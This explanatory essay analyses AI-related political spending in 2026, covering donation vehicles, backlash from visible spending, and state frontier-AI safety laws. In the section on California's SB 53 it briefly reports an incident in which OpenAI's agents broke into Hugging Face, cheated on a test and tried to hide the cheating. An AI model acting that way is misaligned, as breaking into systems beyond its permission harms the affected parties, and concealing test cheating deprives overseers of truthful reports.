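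The donor with shares has by far the most options, provided that no lock-up prevents a sale. If the shares cost almost nothing, selling them would leave about $7.6 million after federal tax, and less in states that also tax the gain. Giving the shares to a 501(c)(4) would avoid the donor's capital gains tax, so the group could use nearly the full $10 million for lobbying, though it might owe tax on any part it used for elections. Giving shares to a super PAC counts as a sale, so the donor would owe the capital gains tax.

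The 501(c)(4) might struggle to use the money well in six weeks. Twenty extra lobbyists at $30,000 a month each would cost about $900,000. Most of the other $9.1 million would probably go to adverts asking voters to call their undecided senators. The donor could also give hard money to those senators, but offering it in return for a vote would be a crime.

The foundation could give the whole $10 million to a charity that already spends $5 million a year. That charity's limit on lobbying would rise from $400,000 to $900,000, but only if it spent all the new money within the year. So at most 5% of the gift would add to the lobbying for the bill. The foundation would do better to pay for an analysis of the bill, answers to a committee's questions, and a team to advise the agency that would write the testing rules if the bill passed.

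Charitable money can also free up money for lobbying. If a 501(c)(4) has been paying for its own research, a foundation could fund similar research at a charity, and the 501(c)(4) could then spend what it saves on lobbying. The grant has to pay for real charitable work, and this helps only if the 501(c)(4) had been spending a lot on research.

A donor-advised fund adds another delay because the charity that runs it must approve each grant. Many of these charities refuse to fund 501(c)(4) groups, even for charitable projects. A donor who wants to use the fund in a crisis should ask about its rules well in advance.

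A donor who keeps shares outside charity gives up a tax deduction, at least for now. From 2026, a deduction saves a donor in the top tax bracket at most about 35 cents in federal tax per dollar given, or $3.5 million on a $10 million gift. If no crisis comes, the donor can still give the shares to charity and claim a deduction then. But a donor who gives them to a foundation now can never use them in an election.

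## When does visible political spending backfire?

A donor can obey every campaign finance rule and still hurt their cause. Voters may turn against a candidate when they learn who paid for the adverts. An attack can publicise the views the attacker wanted to defeat. A nonpartisan issue can become associated with one party. People who trusted the donors' research or advice may start to see it as part of a campaign.

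Researchers have mostly studied how voters react. The costliest backlash of 2026 came from a donor's own colleagues.

### What voters do when they learn who paid

Political scientists have tested this by showing people an attack advert and varying what they know about its sponsor. Brooks and Murov found in *Assessing Accountability in a Post-Citizens United Era* (2012) that an attack from an unknown group helped a candidate more than the same attack from the candidate's own campaign, because viewers blamed the candidate less. In *Attacks without Consequence?* (2015), Dowling and Wichowsky explain that many voters don't connect candidates with outside groups' adverts. A super PAC therefore normally gives its candidate some protection from backlash.

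Naming the donors removes some of that protection. In an earlier experiment, *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), Dowling and Wichowsky found that viewers may discount a group's attack when they know more about who financed it. Ridout, Franz and Fowler (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*. An advert that viewers discount wastes money, but it backfires only if it leaves the candidate it supports worse off than no advert at all. These experiments give little reason to expect that.

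Voters may dislike AI money more than most political money. Guardrails Action, an advocacy group allied with the super PAC Guardrails Alliance, surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* that three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC. A quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stance against AI companies and data centres.

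The survey's sponsor campaigns against AI money in politics. Respondents considered a hypothetical donation with nothing else to weigh it against, while a real voter may never hear about the donation or may care more about inflation. The question also describes a super PAC giving to a candidate, which super PACs can't do.

Even a small fraction of the reaction in the survey would matter, though. Suppose a super PAC's adverts win a candidate 2,000 votes, and the opponent then reveals who paid for them to 50,000 of the candidate's supporters. If 4% of those supporters abandon the candidate, the adverts have produced no net gain in votes.

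In September 2026, about 100 Democratic campaign staffers signed an open letter urging party leaders to reject money from Leading the Future, according to Yildirim (2026) in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. Yildirim describes any association with the group as almost poisonous for candidates. The letter shows that the money had become embarrassing inside the party, which can lose a candidate endorsements and volunteers even if few voters notice.

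Darline Graham's defeat in South Carolina is weaker evidence that visible political spending backfires than it looks. Her opponent's "Data Center Darline" adverts attacked her position on a data centre, which would have hurt her whoever was funding her. Republicans also lost close races all over the country.

Crypto's Fairshake spent just as openly in 2024 and seemed to provoke no backlash from voters. Fortune reported that Josh Vlasto, one of Leading the Future's leaders, was also a spokesman for Fairshake. The two groups used similar methods, but their industries differed in that most voters had no strong feelings about crypto. Voters probably punish a candidate only when they already dislike the donor's industry and a rival has the money to tell them about the connection.

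### Carrick Flynn's primary

The best-known failure by a safety-minded donor was in Oregon's 6th District in May 2022. Carrick Flynn, a first-time candidate who wanted to prevent pandemics, ran in a crowded Democratic primary. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him.

The spending itself became news. When House Democrats' main super PAC also spent about $1 million on Flynn, his rivals jointly condemned it for intervening. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator supported by the campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus, won with about 37% of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 18%.

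Flynn received roughly 13,000 votes, so the adverts cost more than $770 per vote even if they won him every one. But second place in a crowded field is a good result for an unknown candidate, and he might have done far worse without the money. The adverts could have won him thousands of votes while the publicity about Bankman-Fried lost him others. Nobody ran an experiment that could separate the two effects.

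Bankman-Fried's committee spent about $1 million each on Jasmine Crockett in Texas and Maxwell Frost in Florida in the same year, and both won contested primaries. Crockett was already a state legislator, and Frost was a well-known activist with other important supporters. Their wins suggest Oregon's voters weren't simply rejecting a crypto billionaire's money. The money probably hurt Flynn more because there was so much of it and because he had little local record for voters to judge him on instead.

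### Free publicity for the other side

Attacking a candidate gives journalists a reason to write about what the attacker dislikes. Leading the Future's adverts criticised Alex Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's donors, so the adverts exposed it to stories about hypocrisy. Bores used his opponents in his campaign, telling CNN in an interview that Quartz quoted, "I think these Trump mega-donors who are attacking me are terrified". At that point the group had spent $1.1 million against him.

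Neyman, who supported Bores, thought this publicity had improved his chances. Estimates of his chances did rise during the campaign, but that may be because Bores was a good candidate, which would also have given Leading the Future a reason to attack him.

There is better evidence that the spending provoked other donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PACs, told Transformer that the industry's super PAC "motivated me in particular". Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, launched a super PAC called You Can Push Back, which spent nearly $2 million supporting Bores, according to Michigan Public. Public First Action's organisers attributed $20 million in donations around the primary to anger at the industry. If they were right, each dollar that Leading the Future spent against Bores brought its main opponents $2.50. But fundraisers like to tell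 this kind of story, and some of those donors would probably have given later anyway.

Leicht warned that the same thing can happen to safety donors whose money is too concentrated. He also thinks the fight over Bores made politicians avoid AI, because any race that AI money enters becomes a race about AI. He says congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a position. He doesn't name the leaders, and members of Congress introduced dozens of AI bills soon afterwards, though the members who write bills may not be the ones who were hesitating.

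The usual reply is that staying out would have been worse. According to Leicht, political operatives say that if Public First had not defended Bores, Leading the Future would have gained a reputation for ending careers. That supports some spending on his behalf, but it makes $19 million hard to justify. The last few million probably won few votes, and they helped turn the race into a national story about two groups of rich people.

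### Becoming one party's issue

When an issue becomes associated with a party, many people adopt the party's position and pay less attention to the policy. In *Party over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students a proposal for a generous or a strict welfare programme and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students favoured the strict programme if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students favoured the generous one if they thought Republicans did.

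Later work found a smaller problem. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) gave people a more detailed description of a health policy and found that its content affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did. Both experiments tested how people respond when they know where a party stands. A donor would want to know whether donors can make people associate an issue with a party, which neither experiment tested.

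The AI industry risked alienating Democrats by spending visibly on Republicans. Legum and Crosby (2026) report in *Corporate mercenary is a bipartisan profession* that AI executives and companies gave $42 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., in the 2026 election cycle. When it looked as if Democrats might win Congress, the industry turned to Jay Carney, President Obama's former press secretary, to rebuild relations with them.

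Carney was speaking for Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor, when he reported in October that Conway regretted funding Leading the Future. Carney is a partner and the head of policy and communications at Conway's investment firm, SV Angel (Clarke 2026, *Elites Influencing Democrats on AI Policy*). Hashim and Irwin think Leading the Future repeated Fairshake's mistake of attracting donors from both parties and then alienating some of them with partisan moves. Conway had also broken with Fairshake in 2024 over its plans to spend against Sherrod Brown.

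An employee whose job included repairing relations with Democrats conveyed Conway's regret three weeks before an election the party expected to win. Conway may well regret the gift, but he also had a good reason to say so then.

Association with the Democrats would hurt safety donors even after a Democratic victory, because a strong federal standard will need Republican support as long as Trump can veto it. Most Republican voters favour more regulation of AI, so either party could still take up the issue. Leicht warns that a Republican presidential candidate may refuse to meet a donor with roots in the Democratic establishment, and that a left-wing populist may refuse to meet anyone with ties to AI companies.

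Funding both parties may not prevent a backlash. Both networks have an arm for each party, but Conway's case suggests that donors judge a network by its most partisan act. Bipartisan spending also draws its own critics. One reader of Transformer's article on Public First Action accused the group of funding "MAGA conservatives with no real commitments to AI Safety". Leicht prefers many separate groups, which would let a Republican who wants safeguards accept help from a group that isn't attacking other Republicans. The drawback is that these groups would sometimes oppose one another.

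Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran adverts against Lori Trahan, the Democrat whose June 2026 draft bill combined safeguards with preemption of state laws. One advert ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who liked the draft, fears that such attacks will teach sympathetic legislators not to propose compromises. But Trahan's next version protected many more state laws, so the pressure may have worked.

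### Greg Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future announced that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. Stan reports that OpenAI employees criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation.

On June 1, 2026, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later, Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here". He had no plans to give more.

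*How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages and credits the staff with the reversal. *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm, attributes it to fear that staff would leave for Anthropic. That fear would be sensible, because AI companies have offered top researchers pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and losing a few could cost OpenAI more than Leading the Future would have gained.

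Customers also applied pressure, though their role is less well documented than the staff's. By mid-June a boycott campaign called QuitGPT claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). That figure counts pledges rather than cancellations, and the campaign objected to Brockman's $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. as well as to his support for Leading the Future.

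OpenAI employees also gave money to Leading the Future's opponents. Inc. (2026) reported that some pooled more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, and that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores and two other candidates. If employees' objections caused Brockman to keep his $25 million, those objections cost Leading the Future about 60 times as much as the employees gave its opponents. This is the clearest case of backlash in AI politics, because a named donor cancelled an announced gift and told his colleagues about the trouble it had caused them.

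The statement left doubts about whether OpenAI could be trusted. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that the statement omitted the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, who had been among those advising on how to set up the super PAC. The Tech Oversight Project accused the company of lying about its part in creating the group. OpenAI was asking legislators to believe that it supported thoughtful regulation while its president was the best-known funder of a campaign against a legislator who had passed such regulation.

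In an October interview with Politico, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to InoSMI's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation of the interview, he doubted that money in politics would improve people's attitudes to AI and thought the industry had to fix the problems that worried them. Altman was distancing himself from Leading the Future at the time, so he had a reason to call it a failure. He was also talking about public opinion, and a super PAC that fails to improve it can still frighten a legislator or secure a meeting.

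### Whom do safety donors work for?

Safety donors face suspicion about their motives too, and much of it began with Bankman-Fried. He was the most famous supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of using money and time that do the most good. His crypto exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022. Prosecutors said he had used customers' money for more than $100 million in political donations, some of them in other people's names. FTX's new managers asked politicians to return the donations, and his brother's advocacy group, Guarding Against Pandemics, lost its main source of money.

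The fraud caused this damage, and honest political donors wouldn't repeat it. But the pandemic groups were vulnerable because so much of their money came from one person. If a movement has a dozen large donors, a scandal involving one is less likely to ruin a lobbying campaign or embarrass every candidate the movement has helped.

A year later, critics attacked donors who had broken no law. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in important congressional offices. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) described this as covert influence by an organisation with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The fellows were giving those offices the kind of free expertise that Hall and Deardorff describe. Any donor who pays for such experts now should expect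 the same accusation and disclose the funding before a journalist does.

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies control the rules that are supposed to restrain them. Dario Amodei replied that California's safety law, which Anthropic had supported, exempted businesses with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption answers the charge that Anthropic was trying to crush start-ups, but the law could still give Anthropic an advantage over rivals of its own size.

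Amodei made the charge easier to repeat in September 2026, when he called for regulation of all the leading American AI companies. Legum and Crosby point out that he acknowledged government rules would let these companies coordinate without antitrust problems. A slower and safer race may require such coordination, but a cartel would want it too. Since Anthropic's listing in November, critics who say that its wealthy shareholders are buying regulation can also look up what those shares are worth each day.

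Hiding donors' names makes the suspicion worse, especially when the group doing it demands transparency from AI companies, as Public First Action does. Cohen, who gave under his own name, defended the group's use of anonymous money as "pretty standard".

Publishing donors' names would answer the charge of secrecy but create other problems. The experiments suggest that viewers discount adverts when they know more about the donors. Brockman's colleagues could object to his gift because Leading the Future had named him, whereas Public First Action's anonymous donors have faced no such pressure. A group could reasonably compromise by naming everyone who gives more than, say, $100,000. That would identify the people with significant influence over it while protecting an engineer who gives $1,000.

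### A donor's permanent record

Federal campaign donation records are public and searchable, and they list the donor's employer and occupation. This matters for people who might later want to work in government, as many AI safety researchers do.

In May 2025 Trump withdrew his nomination of the businessman Jared Isaacman to run NASA, and later complained that Isaacman had been a Democrat who had never donated to a Republican. Trump had also just fallen out with Isaacman's friend Elon Musk, so the donations may have been a pretext. Trump nominated Isaacman again that November, and the Senate confirmed him. Most people who are turned down for a job because of their donations don't get a second chance, and they may never find out the reason.

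An experiment found a similar penalty in hiring for ordinary jobs. Gift and Gift sent 1,200 résumés to employers in one very liberal and one very conservative American county for *Does Politics Influence Hiring?* (2015). Applicants whose résumés linked them to the locally unpopular party got fewer replies than applicants whose résumés didn't indicate a party. The résumés mentioned political work, which an employer is more likely to notice than a donation in a federal database. But officials who vet political appointees do look for donations.

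A political gift can hurt the donor's career prospects by more than the gift is worth. Neyman values a career in AI policy at $500,000 to $1 million, so a $3,500 gift to a Democrat that lowers a researcher's chance of such a career by even 1 percentage point causes an expected loss of $5,000 to $10,000. The loss is close to zero for a software engineer who will never apply for a government job. So the people best placed to advise officials during a crisis should probably leave the donating to others.

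Staying silent also has drawbacks. Inc. suggested that the job titles of OpenAI's donors might matter more than the amounts they gave, because people who build AI were publicly saying that it needed safeguards. If every expert stays off the public record, legislators will hear about AI's dangers mostly from professional advocates.

### Does a crisis make backlash worse?

Brockman decided against a second gift about six weeks before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so he can't have been reacting to it. The campaign staffers' letter, Conway's regret and Altman's remark all came afterwards. But an election was also approaching, when campaign money gets more attention. The timing fits the idea that a crisis increases backlash but is far from proving it.

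Visible political spending is probably more likely to backfire during a crisis, because more journalists are looking into who funds whom and more of the audience already has a view of the donors. A group that appears within days of an accident and starts buying adverts may look as if it is exploiting the victims. Leicht thinks Washington distrusts newcomers who spend brazenly without a track record, and a donor who has waited for the crisis is likely to be hiring such people.

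The industry should suffer more from this than safety donors do, because after an AI system causes harm, spending against safeguards looks reckless, while spending for them looks more like a warning that people should have heeded. The industry's main network also had no large group of smaller donors to replace Brockman and Conway when they pulled back. Dayen reported in early October that even the industry's biggest tycoons were holding back because their money might hurt candidates more than it helped.

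But safety donors can't rely on voters to tell the two sides apart. The Guardrails Action survey question covered AI super PACs in general, which includes Public First's super PACs because they have donors from AI companies. Sledge treated both networks as AI industry money, and so did Micah Lasher when he won the New York primary. A safety group that runs adverts criticising AI money may also make voters distrust the group's own spending.

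The risk of backfire would be greatest if the next serious accident involved one of Anthropic's models. Public First Action, whose largest known donor is Anthropic, would then be asking Congress for rules prompted by its own donor's failure. Opponents would call the campaign an attempt to shape Anthropic's punishment, and some of the legislators who now welcome the group's help might refuse it. The group could reduce that risk by finding other large donors beforehand and by publicly supporting at least one rule that Anthropic opposes.

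## Can political spending keep pace with AI progress?

Alex Bores launched his congressional campaign in October 2025, for a seat whose winner takes office in January 2027. If he had won and then passed a federal law as fast as California passed its AI safety law, it would have taken effect in January 2028, 26 months after a donation made at his launch. For comparison, 26 months before December 2026, the best model OpenAI had released was o1-preview, an early model that reasons in writing before it answers.

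Federal elections come every two years, while AI companies replace their leading models every few months. State legislatures have moved faster than Congress on AI, so their laws are the best test of whether lawmakers can keep up with the technology.

### Eighteen months of laws and models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier models, the most powerful AI systems. All three laws use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents.

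The dates of the main steps come from LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), LegiPlex (2026) and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

| Date | Step | Some leading models released since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| January 7, 2025 | Scott Wiener introduces SB 53 in California | — |
| March 27, 2025 | New York legislators introduce the RAISE Act | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
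| June 12, 2025 | New York's legislature passes RAISE | o3, Claude Opus 4 |
| September 29, 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| December 19, 2025 | New York's governor signs RAISE | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 |
| January 1, 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | — |
| March 27, 2026 | New York's governor signs a rewritten RAISE | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| May 11, 2026 | An Illinois senator files the AI text of SB 315 | Claude Mythos |
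| July 6, 2026 | Illinois's governor signs SB 315 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 |

SB 53 took effect 12 months after Wiener introduced it, but much of the work came earlier. He had introduced a more sweeping bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, and the governor vetoed it. California took 23 months to get from the introduction of SB 1047 to a law in effect.

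RAISE takes effect on January 1, 2027, 21 months after it was introduced. The governor spent part of that time negotiating what Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) calls a complete rewrite. New York then had to set up enforcement. In September 2026 the governor announced the first full-time hire for the state's new oversight office (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The office opened registration for AI developers on November 10 (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

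Illinois shows how fast a legislature can pass an AI safety bill when the text is ready. An earlier version of the bill, filed in February 2026, never got out of committee (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3312*, 2026). In May the sponsor put new text into SB 315, which originally made technical changes to a law on predatory loans (Digital Policy Alert, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Both chambers passed the new version within 18 days, the House by 110 to 0.

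But the law's main requirements, safety plans and independent audits, don't take effect until January 2028, almost 18 months after the governor signed it. By then Claude Fable 5 will be nearly 19 months old. Having a draft ready saved time in the legislature but didn't shorten the time companies get to comply. Start dates get little public attention, so they may be a good target for safety lobbyists.

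All three laws apply to any model above the threshold, whenever a company releases it, so a new model doesn't make them out of date. Counting new models therefore exaggerates the problem. Political spending loses its value when progress changes what the law needs to contain, which position can win, or what governments can still undo.

### When the rule fits last year's systems

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It requires companies to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists what counts:

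- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm, where "catastrophic" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

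Nobody is known to have been hurt in the break-in, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply. The agents tried to hide that they had cheated on a test, but lawyers could argue over whether this showed a higher catastrophic risk. So the best-known AI incident of 2026 may fall outside a reporting law that California passed less than a year earlier. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

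Fixed fines also become less significant as AI companies grow. Under the New York and Illinois laws, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine was 0.0002% of Anthropic's value at its listing price. The $500 million revenue threshold has held up better because it covers more companies as the industry grows.

### When a position can no longer win

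Industry groups raised most of their money when they could still hope for a federal law that overrode state AI laws without replacing them. By December 2026, no serious bill on advanced AI would override stronger state laws.

New state laws probably contributed to this change. New York's governor signed RAISE eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws (Levi, Cruz Melendez and colleagues, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026), and Illinois followed the next summer. Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Congress could have blocked most of the duties in these laws before they took effect in 2025, but it would now have to cancel duties that companies already have, just after a summer of AI incidents.

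The industry can still use some of what it paid for. Lobbyists who argued for preemption can use the same relationships to argue for a weaker federal standard, but adverts and draft bills written for the old demand are worth much less. Safety donors also risk paying to promote demands that become outdated. Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action supported more public visibility into AI companies, and five months later the company was arguing that transparency rules were no longer enough.

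### When it costs too much to go back

A campaign against a data centre that wins two years late may have to settle for rules on new sites. If a town refuses a permit, the company has to abandon its plans and loses whatever it has spent on them. Once the centre is built, the town may lose tax revenue and jobs by trying to close it, and the company will probably sue.

Some rules can still apply to existing data centres. *Hochul Adds New Restrictions to Data Center Development in New York* (Hallum, 2026) reports that the requirements New York's governor announced in September cover data centre operators as well as developers. Released model weights are harder to control, because a company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

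### What stays useful

Reporting requirements can stay useful after the models that prompted them are obsolete, because legislators don't have to predict what the next model will do. SB 53's list of incidents shows that this is true only if the law defines incidents broadly. A duty to report any unauthorised access to another company's systems would have covered the Hugging Face break-in without mentioning agents.

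It would help if agencies could update the rules, but these laws mostly limit them to giving advice. California's Department of Technology must review the key definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but can only recommend changes to the legislature. If the legislature took as long over a change as it did over SB 53, the new definition would apply from January 2028. New York officials start making recommendations in 2028, and Illinois officials in 2029. No agency in the three states can change the 10²⁶ threshold on its own.

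New York's office has one stronger power, which is to add reporting and publication requirements by regulation under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. It may also pass incident reports to other governments. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a platform that financial regulators already use. Donors who expect fast AI progress should value such powers highly, though a future official who opposes regulation could decline to use them.

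Audits adapt to new models because they check whether a developer is following its current safety plan, which it has to review every year. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. But the developer writes its own plan, and the auditor doesn't have to say whether the plan is strict enough.

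A proposal dropped in one state can also pass in another, as the audit requirement did. The version of RAISE that New York's governor signed in December 2025 required a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version, in March, dropped the requirement, but two months later Illinois legislators passed a law that included one. The money spent on New York's audit clause may therefore have had more effect in Illinois than in New York.

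Trained officials can apply an old law to a new problem, but states have to find those officials first. New York's office made its first full-time hire nine months after the governor signed RAISE. Large developers will pay the office's running costs, so it may mainly lack qualified people. If a donor had funded training in 2024, candidates could have been ready.

### Early money or a reserve?

The case for spending early is strongest for people and proposals, because prepared groups do best in a crisis and a donor can't build such a group in a few weeks. Anthropic seems to agree. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* that in October 2026 the company was hiring someone to build a "presidential engagement" team for the 2028 election. The team will teach candidates of both parties about AI policy and plan for the presidential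 transition. Katie Harbath, who runs a technology policy firm, told Forlini that Anthropic was starting to build relationships with whoever will be in the White House in 2029. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability saw the effort as an attempt to shape or stave off regulation.

A reserve protects donors who predict the future wrongly, because they can still fund whichever proposal has a chance. A donor who spent everything on a transparency bill in 2025 would have had nothing left for the fights over government testing in 2026.

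A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how to balance funding a policy team against holding a reserve. Suppose a donor has $10 million and a team costs $1 million a year. The donor decides now how many years to fund the team and keeps the rest for the first policy window. The reserve is useless without a team, and each extra dollar in it adds less than the one before. The score in the table is therefore the chance that a window opens while the team exists, multiplied by the square root of the reserve in millions of dollars.

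| Years of team | Reserve | Score if the chance of a window is 20% a year | Score if it is 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9 million | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 3 | $7 million | 1.29 | 2.32 |
| 5 | $5 million | 1.50 | 2.17 |
| 7 | $3 million | 1.37 | 1.72 |

With a 20% chance each year, the donor does best to split the money evenly. With a 50% chance, which is closer to what people expect under fast progress, the donor does better to fund the team for three years and keep $7 million in reserve. Fast progress therefore favours a larger reserve in this example, because the team probably won't have to wait long, but it is still a reason to hire the team today. The calculation leaves out anything the team achieves in quiet years, which would favour spending more on the team.

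### What a spending model says about an alarm

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's model of spending on AI safety, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides it each year between research, influence and savings. Influence gets more expensive as more groups compete for it. At some point a "fire alarm" may reveal when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and the funder can then spend all the remaining money.

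The model's recommended spending rate, based on its creators' best guesses, is about 35% of the fund each year until 2030 if AGI is likely to arrive around 2030 and is hard to make safe. The rate is about 12% in an intermediate case and about 6.5% if AGI is hard to make safe but likely to arrive around 2050.

These rates are very little help in deciding how much to hold for a policy window, because the main results assume that the funder spends nothing after the alarm. If the money can't be used in an emergency, the funder will do better to spend it beforehand, which is why the rates appear to count against keeping a reserve.

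The model can also include spending after the alarm, but a reviewer found that its comparison with earlier spending wrongly depends on whether the user counts money in dollars or in millions of dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect of a sum is its square root before the alarm and its fourth root afterwards. If the user counts in millions, $100 million has an effect of 10 before the alarm and about 3.2 after it, so early money looks about three times as good. If the user counts in dollars, the effects are 10,000 and 100, so early money looks a hundred times as good. One of the model's creators planned to fix this by using the same root for both periods and multiplying the later effect by a constant.

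The reviewer thought the mistakes were large enough to make the model's numbers unreliable, though he considered the approach roughly right for somebody who controls the whole budget. No political donor has that control, and when one spends more, other donors may cut back and opponents may respond. The model also leaves out the possibility that a sudden, large increase in spending does harm. Its general conclusion, that funders should spend faster if AGI is near, is sensible for research and training, but I wouldn't use it to set the size of a political reserve.

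### Too few groups and one political bet

Spending early requires groups that can use the money, and Leicht argues that the safety side has too few. When Anthropic wanted to fund advocacy, he says, only a few established 501(c)(4)s had credible political staff. The biggest groups then gain connections and a track record, which bring in more money. AI company employees who become rich will have to overfund these groups or hold off.

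Leicht suggests that donors who can't yet sell their shares publicise what they would fund, so that people can start building organisations for it. Established foundations could pay for the early hiring and polling. He admits that good political staff are scarce and won't take tactical orders from donors.

Leicht also thinks nearly all the money depends on one bet, made up of two decisions by the main safety groups. The groups expect the terms of a federal deal to improve with time, so they try to defeat early compromises. They have also joined child-safety groups, labour unions and populists in an alliance against preemption. Most of these allies would never accept preemption in return for rules on advanced AI, so the safety groups can't easily change strategy. Leicht finds each decision reasonable but wants other groups to bet differently.

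The case for concentrating the money is that Democrats will lead the regulation of technology, and no Democrat can build a majority while opposing labour, child-safety groups, industry and public opinion all together. On this view, a donor should back the one strategy that fits this coalition. Leicht takes the argument seriously, but thinks extra money helps less in a fierce contest than the argument implies. He thinks that once some politicians care about AI safety and have a message that works for them, further spending on the same approach achieves little.

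Events since he wrote in July 2026 mostly favour the main groups. Later federal bills protected more state laws, and Democrats won Congress. Republicans in both chambers of the Illinois legislature also co-sponsored SB 315, which is some reason to doubt that the cause has become partisan. But Congress still hasn't passed a safety law, and Trump might veto one, in which case it would need many Republican votes to override him.

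Waiting for better terms makes less sense if AI progress is fast. Suppose one deal does 1 unit of good a year starting now, and another does 1.5 units a year but starts 18 months later. Over ten years, the later deal does more good, 12.75 units to 10. If only the next three years matter, the early deal does more, 3 units to 2.25. The two deals do the same amount of good over four and a half years.

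The main groups may have lost little by opposing the June draft, since Leicht himself thinks it was almost certain to fail. They could lose much more by opposing a deal that the new Congress is ready to pass. A donor who expects fast progress could fund a group that is free to accept such a deal, but would have to start funding it before anyone knows what the deal will contain.
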